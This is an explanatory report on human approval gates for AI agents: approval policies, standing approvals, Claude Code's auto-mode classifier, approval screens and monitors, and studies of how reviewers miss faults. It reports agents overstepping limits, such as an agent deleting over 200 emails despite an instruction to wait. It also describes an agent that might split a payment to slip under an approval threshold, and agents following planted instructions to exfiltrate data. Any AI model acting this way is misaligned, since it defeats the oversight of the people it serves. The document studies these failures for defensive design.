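# Human approval before AI agents act: consequential, scheduled and recurring actions

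## What an approval gate does

An approval gate is a point where software holds an AI agent's action until a person, called the reviewer, approves or refuses it. The reviewer may be the agent's user or an employee assigned to the task. Companies place gates in front of payments, outgoing messages, deletions and changes to live systems.

The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software, recommends that a person always be able to deny an agent's use of a tool. It does not prescribe how to ask, so products vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Three agents for developers asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents asked only at risky steps such as logging in and paying. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent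 asks before it checks out at an online shop, while Perplexity's Comet browser acts on its own once the user has given it a task.

### Agents and tool calls

A language model on its own only produces text. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) adopts a working definition of an AI agent as a system built on a language model that can plan and take actions towards a goal over several rounds. The agent acts through tools, which are pieces of software that the model can request, for example to search a mailbox, write to a database or send money.

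OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes how a model uses tools. The developer's application sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools. The model may reply with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The application then runs the code and returns the result, and the model either answers the user or makes another call. A tool call for a payment contains a payee, an account number and an amount, but no money moves until the application acts on the call, so the approval gate goes between those two steps.

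An approval gate holds only the actions that are routed through it, though. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that an agent with control of a computer and browser can do whatever a person could do by clicking and typing. A gate on the payment tool would not stop a payment the agent makes through the bank's website.

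People also supervise agents in other ways. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. A gate adds a pause before the agent acts. In the survey of security mechanisms in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), approval at run time is the only category that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. Reviewing afterwards is usually early enough to change code, but it may be too late to recover a payment.

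### One request from start to finish

A company might have an agent that reads supplier invoices and pays them every Friday. At nine in the morning, it opens the accounts mailbox, matches each invoice to an order and proposes a payment for the finance manager to review. This Friday there are twelve invoices. One, from a packaging supplier, is for €4,200, payable to a bank account the company has never paid into before.

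The request starts as a tool call that the model proposes, containing the supplier's name, the account number, the amount and the invoice reference. Before the call runs, the software around the model checks it against a policy. *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework LangChain, explains that developers can write a policy that holds every call to a given tool for approval, or only calls whose arguments meet a condition, such as a file path outside the agent's own folder. All other calls run without human approval, a setting known as auto-approve.

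If the policy requires a person's approval, the run pauses and the software saves the agent's state so that it can resume from the same point. Pan and Hou (2026) built a business system, described in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, that also stores a snapshot of the call's parameters before it sends the approval request. A request can contain only the tool's name, the proposed arguments and a rationale, as in *SemaClaw* (2026), a framework for personal agents. Cloudflare's *Human in the loop*, a guide for developers on its platform, gives typical waits of minutes for one kind of approval and months or years for another.

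An agent may also pause because it lacks a fact, and *SemaClaw* separates these questions from requests for permission. Confusing the two can cause errors. LangChain's software has a separate option for answering an agent's question, and the model receives whatever the person types there as a successful tool result. If the finance manager uses that option to write that the account looks wrong, she stops the payment, but the agent's transcript records the payment call as successful, and the agent may then mark the invoice as paid.

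When a call does need her approval, she can approve it as it stands, edit its arguments or reject it. If she rejects it, the model receives her reason or, if she gave none, a default message that the tool did not run and that the model should not repeat the call unless the user asks. If she edits it, the tool runs with her arguments, and the model receives a note that a person replaced the call and an instruction not to issue the original again. The note matters for payments because a repeated call could pay the supplier twice, and LangChain warns that heavy edits may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once.

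She can also leave the request unanswered. In LangChain's software, it then stays pending and the payment does not run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook for engineers, lists other ways to handle an unanswered request: sending the notification again, proceeding with a safe default, and aborting the task.

If the manager approves, the application runs the call and the bank moves the money. Pan and Hou's system then returns an audit record along with the result. A good record of the payment to the packaging supplier would contain the payee, account and amount as the manager saw them, her decision, the time and the outcome. IMDA lists such logging as a basic component of an agent, with purposes that include accountability, monitoring and debugging.

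### What kind of action the Friday payment is

An action is consequential if it has effects outside the agent's workspace that matter to someone. It is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with an acceptable amount of money, time or effort. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) rates these separately, as impact and reversibility, and the Friday run shows why.

Paying the packaging supplier is consequential whether or not the payment can be reversed. If the agent sends €4,700 instead of €4,200, the supplier can credit the difference on the next invoice, and the mistake takes an email or two to fix. If the new account belongs to a fraudster, a payment of the same amount through the same tool is probably irreversible. Overwriting the only copy of the agent's own scratch notes is also irreversible, but it matters to nobody. You can't tell from the tool's name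 whether a payment can be reversed, because that depends on where the money goes and who receives it.

Engineers often put the two properties in one category anyway. Pan and Hou label a tool "commit" if its effects are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own scope, and every such tool must show a preview first. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists sending money among the actions that need explicit approval, but lists sending email among those that the agent carries out immediately and the user can undo. The guide seems to overestimate how easily a sent email can be undone.

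The Friday payment is also a scheduled action, meaning someone sets it up now to run later. A scheduled action can run once (deferred) or repeatedly (recurring). Shapira and colleagues describe both in OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, where a user can ask the agent to check a calendar in 20 minutes or to send a briefing every morning at seven.

Someone approving payments in advance can check more about a single scheduled payment than about a recurring one. If the finance manager tells the agent on Monday to pay one particular invoice on the 30th, she can check the payee, the account and the amount. When she sets up the Friday run, she approves a rule for choosing payments. She cannot check what it will pay in ten weeks' time, because the suppliers have not sent those invoices yet.

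Some products already relax their approval gates for work that starts automatically. Staufer and colleagues report that actions in HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build agents, require approval by default, but that agents started by an automatic trigger can run in the background without it. A separate problem is what such an agent should do when it needs an answer and nobody is there to give one.

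### Four ways to authorize it

The company can authorize the Friday payments in four ways. They differ most in what follows when the finance manager does nothing.

| Arrangement | What the finance manager does | If she does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmation before each run | Approves the week's payments every Friday | No payments go out |
| Notice with a veto window | Receives the list on Thursday and can cancel until Friday at nine | The payments go out |
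| Standing approval that expires | Approves the Friday run for three months, then decides again | Payments go out until the expiry date, then stop |
| Standing approval that renews automatically | Approves the Friday run once and can end it at any time | Payments go out indefinitely |

A standing approval is one approval that covers many future actions of a stated kind. Some standing approvals expire unless a person makes a fresh decision to continue them, called a re-authorization. This arrangement is opt-in renewal. Under automatic renewal, the approval continues until someone ends it.

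The four also take very different amounts of her time. Confirming each Friday's run takes 52 decisions a year, or 624 if there are always twelve invoices and she has to approve each one separately. An approval that expires every quarter takes four decisions, each covering thirteen runs. Automatic renewal takes one decision at the start. With fewer decisions to make, she could spend longer on each, though the arrangement doesn't require her to.

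A veto window gives the user notice before the agent acts. In the middle tier of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, the agent acts first, then notifies the user and offers a way to undo the action. That is fine for a draft or a changed file, but if the bank will not recall a transfer, the manager learns of it too late to stop it.

A standing approval can also cover much less than a quarter's payments, and a reviewer may grant one almost without noticing. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, describes a setting that keeps a tool approved for the rest of the run. If the manager's approval screen offers that option and she uses it on the first of the twelve invoices, the payment tool will process the other eleven without asking her, including the payment to the new bank account.

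A company can combine these arrangements. IMDA gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount, which leaves smaller ones under a standing approval. How much a person reviews then depends largely on where the company sets the threshold.

### When a gate constrains an agent

An approval gate constrains an agent only if it stops or changes some actions that the same agent would have taken in the same situation without the gate. A person clicking a button is not enough to meet this standard.

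Most designers probably have the reviewer's judgment in mind. The manager sees the unfamiliar account number, phones the packaging supplier and rejects the payment.

Silence can also constrain the agent. If she is on holiday and the company requires confirmation before each run, no money goes out. This constraint is crude because it holds back eleven good payments along with the bad one. Under a veto window, all the payments go out in her absence, and under a standing approval that expires, they go out until the expiry date.

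The agent may also propose different actions because it expects review. If its instructions mention that a manager checks every payment, it might flag the changed account and leave that invoice out of the batch. The gate would then have changed what the agent did, even though the log would contain no refusal. The change may not be one the company wanted. If the instructions mention that payments under €1,000 need no approval, the agent might split €4,200 into five transfers of €840.

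Three common terms describe ways an approver's judgment can fail. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as they accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), describes it as over-trust in a system that has been reliable in the past. Unlike fatigue, automation bias can affect even the only request of the week, if the agent has paid everyone correctly for a year. Rubber-stamping is approving, for whatever reason, without an evaluation that could have led to refusal. By that definition, even a conscientious manager rubber-stamps the new bank account if her screen does not show account numbers.

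This makes a high approval rate hard to interpret. If the manager approves all 52 runs, the agent may have made no mistakes, the prospect of review may have kept bad payments out of the batch, or she may have stopped reading the invoices at some point. IMDA advises organizations to monitor how often people override their agents and how quickly they respond. An average of four seconds for twelve invoices would give the company reason to suspect that she isn't reading them, but to confirm it, the company would need to know what she does with a payment she should refuse.

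An approval gate that stops nothing may still be worth having as a record of responsibility. If an auditor later asks who approved a payment to a new account, the company can name the person and the time. But the record does not recover money that should not have been paid, and it can leave the blame with a manager who had no real chance of spotting the problem.

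## How a system decides which actions need approval

When an agent tries to make a payment, the software first decides whether to block it, run it without approval or hold it for the finance manager. She can refuse only the payments it holds, so even careful review won't stop a bad payment that the software runs without approval.

### Deny, allow or ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* describes the decision in three steps. The software first checks a call against a list of deny rules, and any match blocks the call regardless of the other rules. It then checks the call against a list of allow rules, and any match lets the call run immediately. A call that matches neither list goes to a person.

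With this order, unlisted calls go to the manager by default, so if an engineer gives the agent a refund tool next month and forgets to write a rule for it, she will still get requests about refunds. But she comes last, so a broad allow rule can let calls through without her approval and without anyone noticing. Suppose the company allows payments of up to €5,000 to approved suppliers. The packaging supplier is approved and its invoice is for €4,200, so the rule matches and the money goes to the new bank account. To send that payment to the manager, the allow rule would have to require a known account as well as a known supplier.

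The framework sorts actions by reversibility and impact, the two properties that separated the payments in the Friday run. For five of the invoice agent's actions, the sorting might come out like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Damage if it is wrong | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the accounts mailbox | Nothing to undo | Very small | Allow |
| Emailing a supplier to ask for a missing order number | No | Small | Allow |
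| Paying €300 to an account the company has paid before | Usually | Small | Allow |
| Paying €4,200 to a new account | Perhaps not | Large | Ask the finance manager |
| Raising its own payment limit | Yes, in a minute | Large | Deny |

A company that looked only at reversibility would hold the email for approval, and the manager would spend her time reviewing questions about order numbers. The payment limit is harder to rate because an administrator can easily reset it, but the payments made in the meantime may be impossible to recover. Whoever rates an action therefore has to consider what it makes possible afterwards.

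Coarse categories, such as "all emails need approval", stop harmless actions. Very fine ones become a burden to maintain, according to the framework. A separate rule for every supplier, for example, would need an edit each time a supplier changed banks. Even well-maintained rules are usually applied to one call at a time, so they miss harm spread over several calls. People also often disagree about which actions are risky.

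### What production systems do

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Fifteen of the 21 systems could pause and ask a person. The survey compares approval mechanisms on six dimensions: what the person approves, how much work each approval covers, what triggers a request, which answers the person can give, how the system limits the number of requests, and how much it shows about the action.

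Most production systems ask for approval of a single command or tool call, but a few ask for approval of something larger. For example, Devin, a coding agent, has the user approve a plan at the start and review the finished code at the end.

Triggers for approval vary more. Some systems, in their strictest settings, ask about every action. Others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns, or follow rules the user has written. OpenAI's Codex runs actions automatically inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent can reach, and asks only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary. According to the survey, Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut prompts in its coding agent by 84%. Sandboxing would do little for the invoice agent, because every payment crosses the boundary. Microsoft's Agent Framework can also bring in a person when the agent's confidence is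 low, but this wouldn't help with a well-forged invoice that the agent processes with high confidence.

The most common approval prompt offers yes, no and an option to remember the choice, such as "always allow". That option is also the most common way to reduce the number of requests. Each use creates a standing approval, usually with no expiry date, and the survey found only two systems with any way to narrow the agent's permissions again. A research system called RTBAS requests approval only when it estimates that the risk is high. In controlled experiments, it stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. The survey counts no production system as using this approach, although by its own description Codex comes close.

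These counts are somewhat uncertain. The survey relied on public documentation. Two researchers agreed on categories using a fifth of the sample, then one classified the rest and the other spot-checked the results. The general pattern is probably accurate: products show an approval prompt for one command at a time and include an option to turn the prompts off.

### Gates in software and instructions to the model

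Instead of setting rules, users often tell the agent to ask first, either in the conversation or in a file of standing instructions, such as the CLAUDE.md file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads. No software holds the action, so whether the agent asks depends on the model following the instruction, even though this looks like an approval gate to the user. The survey found this arrangement in five of 14 production policy layers and calls it "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". People who can't program mostly write their rules in plain language, so they tend to get the weakest enforcement.

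*Hedwig* (2026), a study of autonomy in coding agents, ran Claude Code with a file telling it to ask before certain changes, with a file telling it to proceed, and with no file. The study did not count the software's own permission prompts, because those appear whatever the file contains.

An incident in February 2026 shows how an instruction to wait for approval can fail. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected the OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had done well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. The account rests on Yue's own posts on X. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs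 to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces one of them.

Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, attributes the failure to context compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session nears that limit, the agent's software condenses the earlier text. This apparently removed Yue's instruction to wait. A small test inbox might never have reached the limit, which would explain why the problem didn't appear in weeks of testing.

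A software rule that held every deletion for approval would have survived the compaction, because it sits outside the text that the model reads. OpenClaw could have done something similar, since the survey lists allow and deny settings for each agent's tools. Denying the delete tool would have let the agent suggest deletions but not carry them out, as long as it had no other way to delete messages. The agent later apologised and promised that it would not happen again, but compaction could remove that promise from the transcript just as it removed the original instruction.

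Agents can also stop and ask without being told to. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often they do, from coding agents run on 682 tasks in the SABER benchmark. Each task starts from a plausible programming request that causes harm, such as a leaked password or deleted data, if the agent carries it out naively. With no approval system in place, an agent running on the model GLM-5.3-Flash declined or paused for the user before any harm in 9.1% of tasks and caused harm in 19.7%. With DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, the figures were 1.0% and 52.7%.

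These percentages count refusals and questions together. They also don't measure how often the agents asked when they needed to, because an agent can often finish such a task safely without asking, as the GLM agent did in 57.4% of cases. Still, the DeepSeek agent caused harm about fifty times as often as it stopped, so a company that relied on it to ask for approval would have had very little protection.

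### Predicting the person's answer

If rules flag too many actions and agents ask for approval too rarely, a separate program could try to predict the person's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues tested this for data sharing in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data, for example with a travel-booking tool. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never". In five of the scenarios, the assistant also requested data that the task did not need.

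The predictor gives a language model the participant's earlier decisions and some personal details, such as age range and attitude to privacy. It also gives the model suggestions from a program that looks for participants with similar answers and draws on what they chose.

In a test on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, the predictor was right 85.1% of the time. Participants had said yes in 5,244 of those decisions, so always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time. Without any of a participant's earlier decisions, the predictor was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always predicting yes. With earlier decisions from one to four scenarios, its accuracy rose to 77.7%.

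For an approval gate, the errors that matter most are predictions of consent when the user would refuse. The predictor made this error on 15.2% of refusals. Accuracy rose to 94.4% on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the requests, and the user would have to answer the rest.

The test also used only "always" and "never" answers, which together made up about 45% of answers on average. It left out the other 55% or so, in which participants had asked to hear about it next time, even though those answers bear most directly on when to ask. A predictor trained on people's answers will also copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly thought that a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

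The study did not cover payments or deletions. Even for data sharing, participants were least willing to give standing permission in finance, and bank account details were among the items they disagreed on most. The finance manager would therefore have little reason to let such a program answer for her.

### A model as the reviewer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went further and let a model make the decision. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files, and users approved 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a classifier, here a language model that labels actions as allowed or blocked, decides instead of the user. The survey counted no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent, but auto mode, which was already in use that April, comes very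 close to being one.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers:

- Tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, except that Claude Code suspends very broad ones, such as permission to run any shell command. Otherwise the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
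- Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for its action. It also removes the output of tools, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. The classifier applies more than twenty block rules, with some exceptions. The rules cover, among other things, irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, skipping review on shared systems and changing the agent's permissions. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized unless the user's words cover it. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation, since the job might belong to somebody else.

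The system checks actions in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a one-word verdict on each action, and it is told to block when in doubt. If the filter flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding whether to release the action. Actions that the filter lets through don't get this second review.

On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. The full process therefore interrupts work much less often, but it also misses more of the actions it should block. Anthropic collected 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. The filter alone missed 6.6% of these, and the full process missed 17%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, the filter alone missed 1.8% and the full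 process missed 5.7%.

Seventeen percent of 52 is nine actions, and with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out cases where the agent overstepped and nobody noticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The request was related to the action but didn't cover it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that one-time approval as permission for the new action.

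Consent is harder to judge than danger because much of it may not be written down. Suppose the finance manager types "please get the packaging invoices paid today". That clearly covers paying the supplier, but it doesn't settle whether the agent may pay into an account the company has never used. She would probably say no if asked. This classifier would have even less to go on than she does, since the invoice and the old account number would both be in tool output, which Anthropic strips from its input. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, and accepts this in exchange for protection against planted instructions. It also tried rewording the classifier's prompt to fix the errors about consent, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

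Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise switch off every prompt, but arguably a step backwards for those who review each action carefully. It also says auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user.

Auto mode has since become the default. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) first lists it as the starting mode on three subscription plans and then, in a later correction, as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted runs still start in manual mode. Many people who now use the classifier therefore never weighed it against reviewing actions themselves.

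### Later tests of auto mode

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test, which used requests that deliberately left it unclear what the user had authorized. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate over 128 scenarios. In some of those misses, the agent made risky changes by editing files inside the project, and the tiers let such edits skip the classifier. A project file may control a live system, and restoring it through version control does not undo what happened while the wrong version was in use.

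Hyrax reports a more favourable result, citing figures that Anthropic released in August 2026. Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 937, or 89%, and human testers caught 143, or 13.6%. If the figures are right, comparing the classifier with "careful human review" overrates most actual reviewers, though Anthropic was testing its own product. The miss rates of 17%, 81% and 11% come from different collections of actions, so they don't show whether the classifier improved over time. They do fit the explanation about consent, since the classifier did worst where the experimenters had deliberately made consent unclear.

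The October 2026 study by Wu, Chen and colleagues found a different weakness. The researchers ran auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so they tested Anthropic's design rather than the product as sold. With auto mode, 14.8% of the SABER tasks ended in harm, against 19.7% with no approval at all. The researchers also wrote tasks in which an ordinary-looking command starts a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Of these, 62.7% ended in harm with auto mode, against 71.6% without approval.

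A command's text may not reveal what it does. Developers normally run "make clean" to remove temporary files, but the command follows instructions in a separate file, and in one of the study's examples those instructions also delete the source code. The researchers built an alternative called Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a model a list of the changes to approve. If the model rejects them, Caper restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harm fell to 10.0% on SABER and to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden deletions.

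Caper can do this because its isolated copy has no network connection and the software can throw the results away. It cannot undo effects outside the copy, such as a bank transfer. Unless the bank offers a test version of its payment system, nobody can try the €4,200 payment first and look at the result, so the approver has to judge it from the information in the request.

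## What the reviewer sees and whether bad requests are caught

A request can describe the next action accurately and still leave out the reason to refuse it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has permitted the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. If the reviewer approves, the auditor receives the data the user wanted to withhold.

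To refuse this request for the right reason, the reviewer has to know what the user prohibited, where the file's contents came from and where the file is going. A prompt that shows only the next action shows only where the file is going. Hossain and colleagues call this kind of request a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognize it only by connecting it to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, the request itself contains the evidence.

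A careful reviewer could open report.csv and see the raw rows, but checking the file wouldn't always be enough. Suppose an agent gives an outside contractor access to a shared folder on Monday, and on Wednesday asks to save the salary list in that folder. The list contains what it should, and the folder belongs to the company. The reviewer couldn't tell from the file or Wednesday's request that the contractor would be able to read everyone's salary.

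### Four approval screens

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the approval screen matters. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four screens. After two practice trials, each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, six benign and six malicious, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests involved email, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and some followed as many as 12 earlier steps.

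- The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed prompt added the exact arguments of the tool call, such as the file and the recipient.
- The chronological log added the user's original instructions and a full list of earlier events in order of time.
- The Cumulative Consent Ledger, which the researchers designed, contained the same facts as the log but put them together for the reviewer. It quoted the user's restriction, showed the exact action and stated the combined effect in one place, with links to the events behind it.

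In the auditor example, the ledger records that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor if sent. It doesn't mark this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the record with "summary totals only" and decide.

| Screen | Malicious requests approved | Benign requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension score | Workload score |
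| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% | 43.0 |

The first column of results shows the unsafe approval rate, the share of requests deserving refusal that reviewers approved. It fell by more than half from the conventional prompt to the ledger. Most of the drop came from giving reviewers more information, which is unsurprising because the conventional prompt contained no evidence of a cumulative violation.

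The benefit of organizing the information is much less certain. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 malicious requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjustment for the type of task, the length of the workflow and the order of the trials, the difference was 7.9 percentage points in the ledger's favour. The 95% interval ran from 19.7 points in its favour to 3.8 points against it, so there may be no real difference. The researchers did not publicly commit to their analyses beforehand by preregistering the study, and they ask readers to treat the results as exploratory. They also don't report whether they assigned people to screens at random. With 20 people per screen, a few unusually suspicious volunteers could change the approval rates considerably. There is slightly stronger evidence that the ledger saves time. Decisions took about five seconds less than with the log, and the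 interval just excludes zero.

Approvals of benign requests matter too, because a screen that led people to refuse everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero. These approvals fell from 110 of 120 with the conventional prompt to 103 of 120 with the ledger. A drop that small could be chance. If it is real, it would mean many wrongful refusals in ordinary use, where far fewer than half of all requests are malicious. Suppose one request in a hundred is bad and the rates in the table still hold. Out of 1,000 requests, reviewers using the ledger would stop about three more bad ones than reviewers using the conventional prompt, but would wrongly refuse about 58 more good ones, or roughly nineteen for each additional bad one stopped. A company might accept that for payments to new bank accounts, where a wrongful refusal means a phone call and a day's delay, but probably not for routine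 emails. The rates might also change, since people who rarely see a bad request may stop looking for one.

The ledger did not help with every kind of harm. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single statement is too compressed for such cases, and that the reviewer may need a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. Thirty requests are too few to be conclusive, but the lack of improvement is concerning because the ledger was built to reveal connections across steps.

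### Keeping a record of earlier steps

The volunteers saw correct statements. In a working product, software has to produce these statements, and any violation it misses won't appear on the reviewer's screen.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor for this. It records the agent's actual tool calls and their effects, and ignores the agent's own account of what it did. When the agent writes a file, the monitor gives that file the ancestry of everything the agent read to produce it. This is deliberately over-inclusive, since some of those inputs may not have ended up in the file. The file of totals the user wanted would also descend from the raw invoice rows, so ancestry alone cannot distinguish it from the file the user prohibited. The monitor therefore also checks how the agent derived the file against the user's restriction. It returns a verdict of allowed, violation, or, if the record is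 incomplete, unknown.

The monitor flagged 107 of 120 scripted requests that broke the user's rules, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on 120 benign requests. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones, which people also found harder to catch. With its memory of earlier steps removed, it caught only 16 of those 80. Without the user's restriction to compare against, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a general warning about sensitive data is a poor substitute for the user's instruction.

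The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In simulated runs with two small language models, an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B carried out unauthorized actions in 52 of 120 malicious runs without the block and in 6 with it. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, the figures were 58 and 7. The block interfered with legitimate work in four of 120 benign runs for each agent. These tests differ too much from the volunteers' task to compare directly with the 24.2% that people let through. But they suggest that software should refuse clear violations itself and send a person the requests it can't resolve, with a note of what evidence is missing, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

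All of this assumes a complete record of events. When some were missing, the monitor caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every action with an unknown verdict cut completed benign work to 76.7%. Such gaps are likely in a real company. For example, an employee might export the raw rows by hand and put them in a folder the agent uses, and the monitor would have no event linking the new file to the old one.

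### Checks that miss the fault

Volunteers using the ledger approved 7 of the 40 malicious requests in which the call itself contained the violation. These requests were among the easiest to catch. The volunteers had all the facts on one screen and presumably read at least some of them.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded in detail what people do when they check an agent's work. Each of the 36 participants, who had at least basic Python skills, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in a third of the tasks. In another third, it contained an error that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the rest, it contained a silent defect, an error that passed the check. The researchers had warned participants that the check covered only basic functionality.

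Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rarely missed defects out of laziness, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond running the required check. The problem was what they chose to check. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might well not reveal this, and a test with a cancelled charge wouldn't either. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants tested something relevant to the task's requirements in 40 of the 71 cases, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of the 35, they looked at the evidence but didn't realize what it meant.

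People reviewing an approval request have less time and fewer tools than these programmers had, and they can easily make the same mistake with an invoice. If the finance manager adds up the lines and confirms that they come to €4,200, she has checked the amount but not whether the new bank account belongs to the packaging supplier.

People who missed a defect usually didn't realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Programming skill helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, although those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing reviewers should probably care more about their knowledge of the work than their knowledge of the agent, and it shouldn't take a reviewer's confidence as evidence that nothing was missed.

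Two results hint at what helps people catch silent defects. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group and the tasks differed in difficulty, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The share of silent defects participants fixed also rose from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed. They didn't check more often, but they were better at recognizing a defect when they had the evidence. Since everybody received this feedback, practice could explain some or all of the improvement.

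### Following the agent's path

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to point people to the right check by presenting an agent's steps better. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants reviewed the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and displays a trace, a running record of its steps, reasons and screenshots.

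The first study used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent failed to find a youth price and estimated one, and only three of the six participants noticed.

In the second study, the researchers summarized finished runs in three formats: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each format came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the gap. Several participants who accepted wrong answers wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or logical. A flowchart encourages people to judge the process, but an agent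 can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on a page.

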